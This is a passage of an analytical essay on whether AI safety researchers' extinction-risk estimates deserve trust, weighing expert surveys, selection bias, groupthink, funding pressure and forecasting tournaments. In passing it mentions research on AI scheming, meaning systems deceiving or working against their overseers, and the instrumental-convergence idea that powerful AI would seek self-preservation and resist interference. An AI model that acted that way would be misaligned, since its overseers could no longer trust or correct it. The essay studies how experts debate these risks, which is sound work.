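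Optimists about AI would readily accept that it will become extremely powerful. People who believe powerful AI would destroy humanity may avoid careers in building it, so a survey of AI researchers could undercount them.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project with ties to the AI safety community, has run the longest series of such surveys. Katja Grace, who leads the project, and her colleagues write to people who have published at leading AI conferences, whatever those people think about risk.

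| Edition | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% on the general question |

Researchers answered the latest edition of the survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

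Respondents to the general question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

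The median on the general question had been 5 per cent in 2023, but opinion may have changed less than this doubling suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when the share answering 10 or more rises just above half. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that this share was already between 38 and 51 per cent in the 2023 survey, depending on the wording.

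The respondents can't have been reacting to Coxon's resignation or the attack on Hugging Face, which both happened more than 18 months later. That makes their answers more independent of the recent alarm, but also out of date. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer survey by the news site Cybernews, which reached only 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 30 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 per cent found it not at all plausible. A "major risk" could mean almost any probability, so these answers can't be used to update the figure of 10 per cent.

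### Researchers who didn't answer

Nine out of ten people invited to the latest survey didn't reply. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results exaggerate how worried the profession is. A reader raised this objection in the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm.

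We can calculate how much difference this would make. If a share x of all researchers is worried, and worried researchers are r times as likely to reply as the rest, then:

worried share of respondents = rx / (rx + 1 − x)

Christiano used this kind of calculation in his reply to the objection. In 2023, about 40 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If such people had been three times as likely as others to respond, the true share would have been about 20 per cent. He thought that even a twofold difference would be surprising, and that the true figure was probably between 30 and 50 per cent. In the latest edition, the share was 51 per cent. A threefold difference would lower it to 26 per cent, and a 1.5-fold difference would lower it to 41 per cent.

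Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team offered payment to attract people with no special interest in it. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit on seeing the word "extinction". Women responded less often, at about 66 per cent of the base rate, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 69 per cent for authors with more than 1,000 citations. If the profession saw almost no danger, differences of that size would not raise the median to 5 per cent.

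Her best evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to have answered a survey to promote their views on it, so enthusiasts can't be responsible for the result.

But this defence has a weakness, because the answers least affected by selection are also the least informative. Someone who has hardly considered the question may write 5 per cent because it sounds suitably small, and might have written the same if AI were perfectly safe. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, but they are the ones who may have read the community's arguments and selected themselves.

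The survey works better as a reply to the claim that only cultists worry about AI. Even a threefold bias towards worried respondents would leave about a quarter of published researchers giving a 10 per cent chance or more to extinction or something comparable, and most of them don't work on AI safety. An outsider can accept this without adopting 10 per cent as an estimate.

### Answers that depend on the question

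Small changes in a question's wording can affect survey results more than who replies. In 2023, one version of the extinction question asked about catastrophe from any future AI advances, and another asked only about catastrophe from human inability to control AI. The second is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, yet the median answer was 5 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the second. Different respondents answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent.

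The effect is larger for dates. According to Portfolio, the latest respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2098. The definitions differ slightly, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of 56 years.

The most extreme case comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) reports that people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5 per cent. People who saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" had a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

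Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million would write 0 or 1 per cent rather than 5, and that she knows of only one study with this result. She is probably right that the format effect doesn't explain all the high answers in her surveys. But if changing the format can move people's answers that far, many of them had no settled estimate before they were asked.

Surveys also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The threshold was a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. AI Impacts asks about far worse outcomes, extinction or permanent disempowerment, but Grace admits that nobody knows how her respondents divide the probability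 between the two.

Open questions give different results. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. The wording and date differed from those of the 2023 survey, but the most likely reason for most of the gap between the results is self-selection, because people who expect a catastrophe are more willing to attend an event about one.

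### Two ways to read unfamiliarity

If AI researchers worry less than the AI safety community does, perhaps they don't know the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people, mostly academic researchers in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 per cent replied.

About 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a person can think that a danger deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it.

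Field also asked about instrumental convergence, Yudkowsky and Bostrom's argument that powerful systems would seek resources and resist interference. He writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but his detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had at most heard the name. Those who knew it were less likely to call the risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

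Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, outsiders should give less weight to the sceptics, just as they would to someone who doubted that HIV causes AIDS but had never heard of a retrovirus. But Trammell's filter would produce the same correlation between scepticism and unfamiliarity. Most people who can explain what a trine is believe in astrology, because unbelievers rarely learn the vocabulary. Likewise, researchers who find the first steps of the case for AI risk implausible may never read far enough to learn about instrumental convergence.

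The survey can't easily separate these explanations. Fewer than a dozen respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's work, and they were unusually familiar with the terms and unusually worried. Few people in the sample knew the terms well, so this small group may account for much of the correlation. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Just over half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most didn't know the name for the argument.

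A better test is to show the arguments to people who didn't choose to read them. Field assigned respondents at random to read one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention extinction. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have made people more worried. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different readings had similar effects.

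This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the case, because the excerpts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past them, or about 22 for each text. A longer trial would have to pay sceptics to read the whole argument, including the steps after the point where they would normally stop, and then record how many changed their minds.

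## Checking what it costs a member to disagree

Even a survey that reached every member of a group could mislead if some of them hid what they thought. Doubters who would lose friends, jobs or grants by giving a low p(doom) may give a high one or say nothing.

Suppose a group has 100 members. If the danger from AI is high, 80 of them privately think so and 20 doubt it. If the danger is low, 40 think it is high and 60 doubt it. When everyone speaks freely, a member picked at random is twice as likely to call the danger high if it is high than if it is low (80/40). Suppose instead that three-quarters of the doubters publicly call the danger high. Then 95 members will call it high if it is, and 85 will if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.1 (95/85).

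A penalty for dissent doesn't make open doubt weaker evidence. A random member is three times as likely to voice doubt if the danger is low as if it is high, whether all the doubters speak (60 versus 20) or only a quarter of them do (15 versus 5). So an outsider who learns that members are penalized for disagreeing should give less weight to their agreement, but not to their dissent. Counting the open doubters isn't enough unless the outsider also knows how strong the penalty is, because ten could be half of the 20 doubters expected if the danger is high or a sixth of the 60 expected if it is low.

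Penalties can also make people hide their fears about AI. Until May 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI researcher who recalled "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Such pressure is a reason to discount reassuring statements. It would also fit Coxon's report that executives who sound measured in public are frightened in private.

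Outsiders can't observe members' private doubts, but they can compare members' anonymous answers with their signed ones, or listen to former members who no longer need the group's approval. They can also find out what happened to members who dissented in public.

### Groupthink

In 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis published the best-known study of hidden doubt in groups. He defined groupthink as the way people think in a close-knit group when their desire to agree overrides their motivation to assess the alternatives realistically. One of his main examples was President Kennedy's advisers, who went along with the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 although some had serious doubts. The symptoms he listed include self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and an illusion that everybody agrees. Janis expected groupthink mainly in cohesive groups that were cut off from outside opinion,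 had a leader who pushed a favourite option, and faced a stressful threat.

Later tests have supported only part of Janis's theory of groupthink, although it sounds a lot like a description of a circle of friends in Berkeley who expect the end of the world. In a 1977 laboratory study by Matie Flowers, teams whose leaders promoted their own solution early came up with fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Team cohesion made no clear difference. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues systematically rated historical accounts of the government decisions Janis discussed. They found that faults in how a group was organised and led predicted groupthink, but cohesion and stress did not. Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms also appear in many ordinary groups that lack Janis's conditions, so they are a poor way to identify unusual groups.

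Many AI safety researchers share houses, friends and partners, but this is weaker evidence of groupthink than it seems. Outsiders have more reason to worry when leaders announce their estimates first or when nobody in a meeting is assigned to argue the other side.

Some scientists have warned of groupthink in research on scheming, meaning attempts by AI systems to deceive or work against the people in charge of them. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they point out that most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour came from a small, overlapping set of authors who had already argued that superintelligence might be near. They compare this work to ape-language research fifty years ago, when researchers hoping to find language in chimpanzees read too much into the animals' behaviour. These concerns are a good reason to check the experiments carefully, but they don't show that anyone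 on those papers kept a doubt to themselves.

### Critics whom members don't hear and critics whom they distrust

A group can also keep believing something false without silencing any of its members. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways this happens. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear from relevant critics, often by accident, because they get their news from friends who think as they do. People in an echo chamber may hear critics all the time but have learnt to distrust them.

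A good objection can change minds in a bubble, because the people inside had never come across it. The same objection can backfire in an echo chamber. If a leader has warned that outsiders will attack the group out of ignorance or malice, each attack makes the leader look more trustworthy.

There are signs of both in AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in mainstream venues. According to Transformer, one of their reasons was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which is how bubbles form. A member who had spent several years around the field gave a more worrying description, based on impressions rather than data. In this account, colleagues tend to presume that people who don't share their view are wrong, and to explain the disagreement by assuming that those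 people haven't engaged with the arguments, reason badly, are too frightened to face the truth, or are evil.

But members do sometimes answer outsiders on the merits, as Alexander answered Pinker's points about intelligence. Sceptics also speak up on the community's own sites. For example, one commenter on the forum post *The AI people have been right a lot* defended their long-held doubts about effective altruists' shift towards AI safety, saying there was no clear evidence that the movement had changed the course of AI for the better.

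The cult accusation can also create an echo chamber among people who accept it. Someone who believes that AI safety is a doomsday cult already has a reason to ignore everything its members say, including any sound arguments.

### What a healthy community would look like

The philosopher Helen Longino holds that a community's agreement deserves trust when its members expose their claims to effective criticism, and she gives four conditions for such criticism. Boaz Miller gives three conditions under which shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus, rather than luck, bias or a misunderstanding about words. An outsider can turn all seven conditions into questions about a community.

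| Condition | Question for an outsider |
|---|---|
| Venues for criticism (Longino) | Can critics publish where members will see it? |
| Uptake (Longino) | Do members answer criticism and sometimes change their minds? |
| Public standards (Longino) | Can a critic appeal to rules of evidence that members accept? |
| Tempered equality (Longino) | Does a good objection count whoever makes it, allowing for real differences in expertise? |
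| Social calibration (Miller) | Do members mean the same thing by their words and agree on what counts as evidence? |
| Consilience (Miller) | Do different kinds of evidence point to the same conclusion? |
| Social diversity (Miller) | Do people with different employers, backgrounds and politics agree? |

The community does badly on calibration because members use p(doom) to refer to different events. It also does badly on consilience for the premise that powerful AI would destroy humanity, because most members rely on versions of one argument. It has become more diverse now that people like Hinton and Tsimerman are also worried.

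*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. The pilot also had no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, so it can't show that alignment researchers check one another's work less than other machine learning researchers do.

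Anyone can write for LessWrong, but its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, is more selective. Transformer explains that people who want to join must first win the trust of existing members, even if they already work in alignment research.

### How the field's institutions fit together

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the community develops its ideas and sustains itself by analysing its online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that the community's recruitment and knowledge production reinforce each other. To illustrate, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and takes a job at an AI company, where she spends her spare time reading safety papers on the forums that first drew her in.

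This student would have a lot to lose by disagreeing, because her friends, career advice and reading all come from one network. Shazeda Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the Overthink podcast, that the community has its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, and that its members build quickly on forum posts that nobody has peer-reviewed. She also said that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest, and that many seemed to want a place to discuss these ideas without stigma.

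Ahmed is an open critic of the field. On the podcast she called the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and the fear of extinction speculative. But her account of the institutions is easy to check, and much of it matches what members say themselves. It is harder to tell what the account implies, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, and a student of economics might also get her friends, training and job from people who share her assumptions. To find out whether members hide doubts, researchers would need public and private estimates from the same people.

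Someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, and the post got three comments. One reader found the text hard to follow, the poster explained that someone else had written it, and the third comment was about formatting. In Longino's terms, the critics had a venue but no uptake. This is only one post, though, and most posts about papers get little discussion.

### Cremer's criticisms

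In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer, an insider in effective altruism, criticised its members' preference for "value-aligned" colleagues, meaning people who share their aims and outlook. People who agree get more done with the same money in the short run, but Cremer argued that they are worse at noticing their mistakes, which everyone makes because it is uncertain how to do good. She also worried that members deferred too readily to leaders whom they considered exceptionally intelligent.

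In *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, other would-be reformers make the stronger claim that effective altruists usually call people “value-aligned” for accepting a whole package of philosophical, political and methodological views, and rarely just for wanting to do the most good possible. If that is right, and employers and funders select for value alignment, then someone who rejects part of the package is less likely to get jobs and funding, even if nobody gets angry with them.

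In 2021 Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising the methods of research on existential risk. Cremer wrote afterwards that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. She said people had argued with them about whether the work should appear at all, and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. This is first-hand testimony about the consequences of dissent. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that fears about funding were unwarranted, but admitted seeing important people give weak answers to good criticism.

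Both could be right, because a researcher who wrongly expects to lose a grant keeps quiet in the same way as one who expects it correctly. Researchers can therefore be afraid to speak even when funders are generous. Some critics say that there are few examples of suppressed criticism because the suppression works. That may be true, but a lack of examples would then seem to support the claim, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained about this kind of claim in Yudkowsky and Soares. Named cases and statements by people who admit that they held something back are much better evidence.

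Cremer also proposed reforms, including protection for whistleblowers. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows?* expresses surprise at how little public discussion the proposals received, even after Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed.

### Who works together and who pays

Some of the sharpest critics of AI safety are researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as biased algorithms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often people from the two fields write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from about 102,000 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the selected papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within the same field.

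The split is less stark than this suggests. About half of those 4,564 people fell into a mixed category, because their papers used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller could also connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics authors through a chain of up to five collaborations, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. The fields are therefore further apart than chance would put them, but not hugely so. In any case, the paper has little to do with estimates of extinction risk. People can read and answer critics they never co-author papers with, and many researchers who publish on the robustness or security of AI systems have probably never belonged to the AI safety community.

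Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that those with a technical focus collaborated across disciplines less often than the others. They recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so the most insular researchers may be missing. But they also say that when scholars criticised AI safety for ideological uniformity and for neglecting AI's effects on society, the field widened in response to include work on governance and on whole systems of people and machines.

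Funding may matter more than co-authorship, because a funder can end someone's career in the field without arguing with them. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer. A small circle of donors with similar views also pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers. US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so a non-profit that offends these donors has few other sources of money. Funders and researchers often live and work in the same few buildings, so someone who attacks a grant-maker's favourite idea may also have to see them socially.

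The $205 million is a total, not a share, so it doesn't show how concentrated the funding is. AI companies also employ many safety researchers and put different pressures on them, so someone whose estimates are too low for the donors might do well at a company, and someone too alarmed for a company might get a grant. Critics also don't always lose their funding. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published this unflattering description of it.

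### Whether a wide range of estimates shows open minds

Members' estimates differ widely. Mowshowitz has put the risk at about 70 per cent and Alexander at about 20. Both fall between Yudkowsky's near-certainty and the very low figures some of Carlsmith's reviewers gave. A group that punished every departure from an official figure would be very unlikely to produce such a range.

Members also disagree about strategy in public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes the movement for sounding the alarm before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts what mistakes the community had made. Their answers, listed in *Big picture AI safety introduction*, included insularity, a lack of independent thought, encouraging a race to build AI, and campaigning for a pause. Some also challenged the assumptions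 behind the standard story of an AI takeover. People who feared serious punishment for such opinions would be unlikely to share them in an interview meant for publication, although the most frightened may have declined to take part.

Still, people can disagree widely about the size of a risk while agreeing on nearly everything an outsider would question. Suppose two members each see a 95 per cent chance that AI will become extremely powerful, and a 95 per cent chance that such systems would destroy humanity if developers failed to align them. One gives developers a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the other gives them a 90 per cent chance. Their overall estimates are 9 per cent and 81 per cent, but they disagree only about how likely developers are to fail. Just as medieval theologians could argue over how many souls were damned when it was unwise to doubt that hell existed, members may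 be free to disagree about the estimate without being free to question the beliefs behind it.

The same goes for most arguments about strategy. Two people who disagree about whether to campaign for a pause may both assume that superintelligence would kill them. Outsiders should instead find members who reject a particular premise and see how others treat them.

Paid contests are some of the best evidence of how the movement treats members who disagree. *The Strange Shortage of Moral Optimizers* mentions a $100,000 incentive for criticism of effective altruism, and reports that the movement's forum receives good-faith critics very positively if they share its aims, which leaves open how it treats critics who don't. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays about AI risk, including some that attacked premises on which many of its own grants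 depended. Quintin Pope won one of the two first prizes for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to leap suddenly beyond their developers' control. Other winners argued that transformative AI had less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043, and that AI systems were very unlikely to become deceptive by default.

Ahmed and colleagues see such competitions as one way the community sustains itself, and the two views are compatible. A funder that sets the question and picks the judges still controls the terms of the discussion, even when a sceptic wins. It would be more impressive if judges had changed their own estimates, or if later grants had funded the winners' ideas.

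The case of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu is harder to interpret. All three worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that Open Philanthropy funded, before they founded Mechanize. Members of the community have since attacked them fiercely, but largely for starting a company that aims to automate all work. Their treatment doesn't show how the community would have reacted if the three had only rejected the argument for doom.

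### Complaints from the other direction

Some people say the community also shuts out anyone who is too pessimistic. *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced* (funnyfranco, 2025) argues that safety researchers can say humanity might not survive AI, but lose their audience if they say it won't. There is an obvious motive for this, since researchers are unlikely to get grants to work on a problem they describe as hopeless.

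This is weak testimony because funnyfranco claims to be an outsider with no funding or position to lose, and so can only guess at the pressure on members. The essay scored −5 on the Effective Altruism Forum, perhaps because readers disliked its conclusion or thought it badly argued. Yudkowsky, who is nearly as pessimistic as funnyfranco, remains one of the most famous people in the field.

If members did avoid both extremes, their public estimates would be closer together than their private ones. The average might be about right, but an outsider would overestimate how closely members agree.

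### Abuse in offshoot groups

Critics who call the community a cult often point to abuse in small groups on its fringes. The most notorious of these groups is the Zizians, who grew out of the rationalist scene in the San Francisco Bay Area. Prosecutors have charged several people associated with the group in connection with killings.

Crimes like these are evidence about the wider field's estimates only if the process that led to the crimes also produced the estimates. An outsider can ask whether the people who gave the estimates lived under the abusive group's leaders, learnt their views there, or had reason to fear its punishments. There is no sign of this for Hinton or for the thousands of machine learning researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys, and they would presumably have given the same estimates if the Zizians had never existed.

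A much less lurid allegation deserves more attention because it concerns a place where people worked on the estimates. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in 2021 that she had been under pressure there not to publish an estimate of when AI would arrive, on the grounds that open discussion might bring it sooner. Other people who knew the institute disputed parts of her account. If she was right about this, her colleagues in those years may not have heard one another's doubts about timelines, so outsiders should give less weight to their agreement.

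Abuse could also matter indirectly, because leaders who drive out people for reporting misconduct may well do the same to people who question their forecasts. Almost any movement with thousands of members will contain some abusers, so an outsider would have to find out how the wider community's leaders responded to complaints. In the case of the Zizians, other rationalists had publicly warned people to stay away from the group before it made national news.

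## Comparing the estimates with outsiders' views and with past forecasts

People outside the AI safety community have also estimated the chance of extinction, and most of them had no friends, jobs or grants that depended on the answer. If their estimates were close to the community's, group loyalty would be a poor explanation of either set. Where the estimates differ, a reader can check which group's past forecasts about AI were more accurate. Neither comparison requires judging the community's culture.

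### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran the largest comparison of this kind from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people who had done very well in earlier contests on shorter-term questions. The other 80 were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and similar threats.

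Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online with people of their own type, and later with the other type. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and sometimes also rewarded people for predicting what their peers would forecast. The second method is useful for questions like extinction by 2100, because nobody could collect a prize for getting those right. But it rewards people for knowing what others think, whether or not the others are right.

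According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, a gap that hardly narrowed over months of argument.

This looks bad for the community, because people with excellent forecasting records heard the case for AI risk and estimated the risk at about an eighth of the experts' figure. The experts weren't a neutral panel either, since the Institute reported that about 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

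The opinions of 89 superforecasters aren't independent, any more than those of 89 Anthropic employees would be. Superforecasters tend to use the same method, starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting a little. That works well for elections and wars. If it works badly for a technology with no precedent, they will all be wrong in the same direction, and talking to one another first won't have corrected the error.

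### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger spent eight weeks trying to find out why. The worried participants were all experts, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. At the end, the median probability given for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), presents the project as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

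Field found that the researchers who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried, but he could give his sceptics only a few minutes of reading. The Institute's sceptics had two months to put their objections to worried participants and remained sceptical, so lack of exposure can't fully explain scepticism. The worried participants also remained worried after listening to able critics for two months, so they weren't worried merely because they had never met any. But the Institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the study can't show how two months of argument would affect someone undecided.

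Despite their different headline figures, both groups gave a chance of around 90 per cent that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They therefore roughly agreed on the first premise of the short argument that Cappelen and his colleagues discuss, which is that AI will become extremely powerful. They disagreed about what would happen next, and how soon.

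80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights a surprising result about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. This question covered more outcomes than the one about 2100, so the answers aren't directly comparable. Still, an outsider who quotes the sceptics' 0.12 per cent to show that they think AI is harmless has misunderstood them. Many of them expected change to come slowly enough for people to deal with most of it this century.

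### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three were scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

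| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The last column gives likelihood ratios in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying them gives about 65, which overstates the evidence because the four results aren't independent. The same improvements in language models led to all of them. If the results amount to little more than one surprise, the combined ratio is nearer 3.

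The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was about 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect too much of whatever technology they study, and AI happened to be the field where that tendency made their 2022 forecasts more accurate.

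Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. Only a few of the resolved questions were about AI, so the tournament could have missed a link between skill at forecasting AI and views about extinction. Still, nobody can yet settle the size of the risk by finding the tournament's best forecasters and adopting their figure.

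In November 2025 the Institute launched a standing panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer new questions roughly every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports when experts and superforecasters expected AI to outperform a professional in the top 10% of every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed this would happen before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The superforecasters' date was slightly earlier, although in 2022 they had expected slower progress than the experts. The Institute has warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

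### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Supporters of the community often cite famous scientists who became worried late in life, such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls Bengio the most cited living scientist. In 2023 he put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 per cent. Both men had established their reputations long before they had any public view on extinction, and being alarmed meant regretting part of their life's work. The pressures that the cult accusation describes are unlikely to have caused their alarm.

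Famous converts can mislead because, among thousands of eminent computer scientists, a few would probably change their minds whatever the evidence, and reporters write about those few. An outsider can avoid this problem by looking at a group chosen for another reason. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, and the committee didn't choose them for their views on AI risk. Hinton and Bengio are now very worried, while LeCun thinks the fear is absurd.

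Anyone who cites the first two should cite the third. LeCun started as a junior researcher in Hinton's laboratory, and the three men worked together on and off for decades, so they share much of their evidence about neural networks. They still disagree, which suggests that knowing how the networks learn isn't enough to determine whether very powerful ones would destroy humanity.

Bengio says he had met the arguments years earlier but didn't take them to heart until ChatGPT appeared. He is a good example of the second believer in Goldman's account, who hears someone else's reasons and might have rejected them. Bengio did more or less reject them for years, and then the systems improved faster than he expected. His agreement is therefore some evidence for the arguments, though weaker than if he had reached the same view without reading the community's work.

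### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier", the letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026, is harder to interpret. It asks for the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it, and so could someone worried mainly about cyberattacks. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, says that the signatories came from all the major AI companies, which makes it difficult to attribute the letter to the culture of any one of them. But the signatures can't be converted into a p(doom), and nobody knows why other employees didn't sign.

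*Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report in The Straits Times that draws on a dozen employees, shows how these people influence one another. When Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat, "Jacob took the group chat public." Staff at rival companies talk about the danger in encrypted chats and at private dinners.

These messages make the marketing theory much less plausible, because the employees were telling one another in private what Coxon told the public. But they are also evidence that the employees share opinions as well as worries, so an outsider can believe they are all sincere and still count them as a small number of independent opinions. They even use the same phrase. Coxon wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, and Hubinger confirmed that they "really do earnestly believe"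 it. AFP's *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026) reports that six days after Coxon's post, the former Google DeepMind researcher Bilal Chughtai began his own warning with "I earnestly believe". By then Chughtai had joined BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI.

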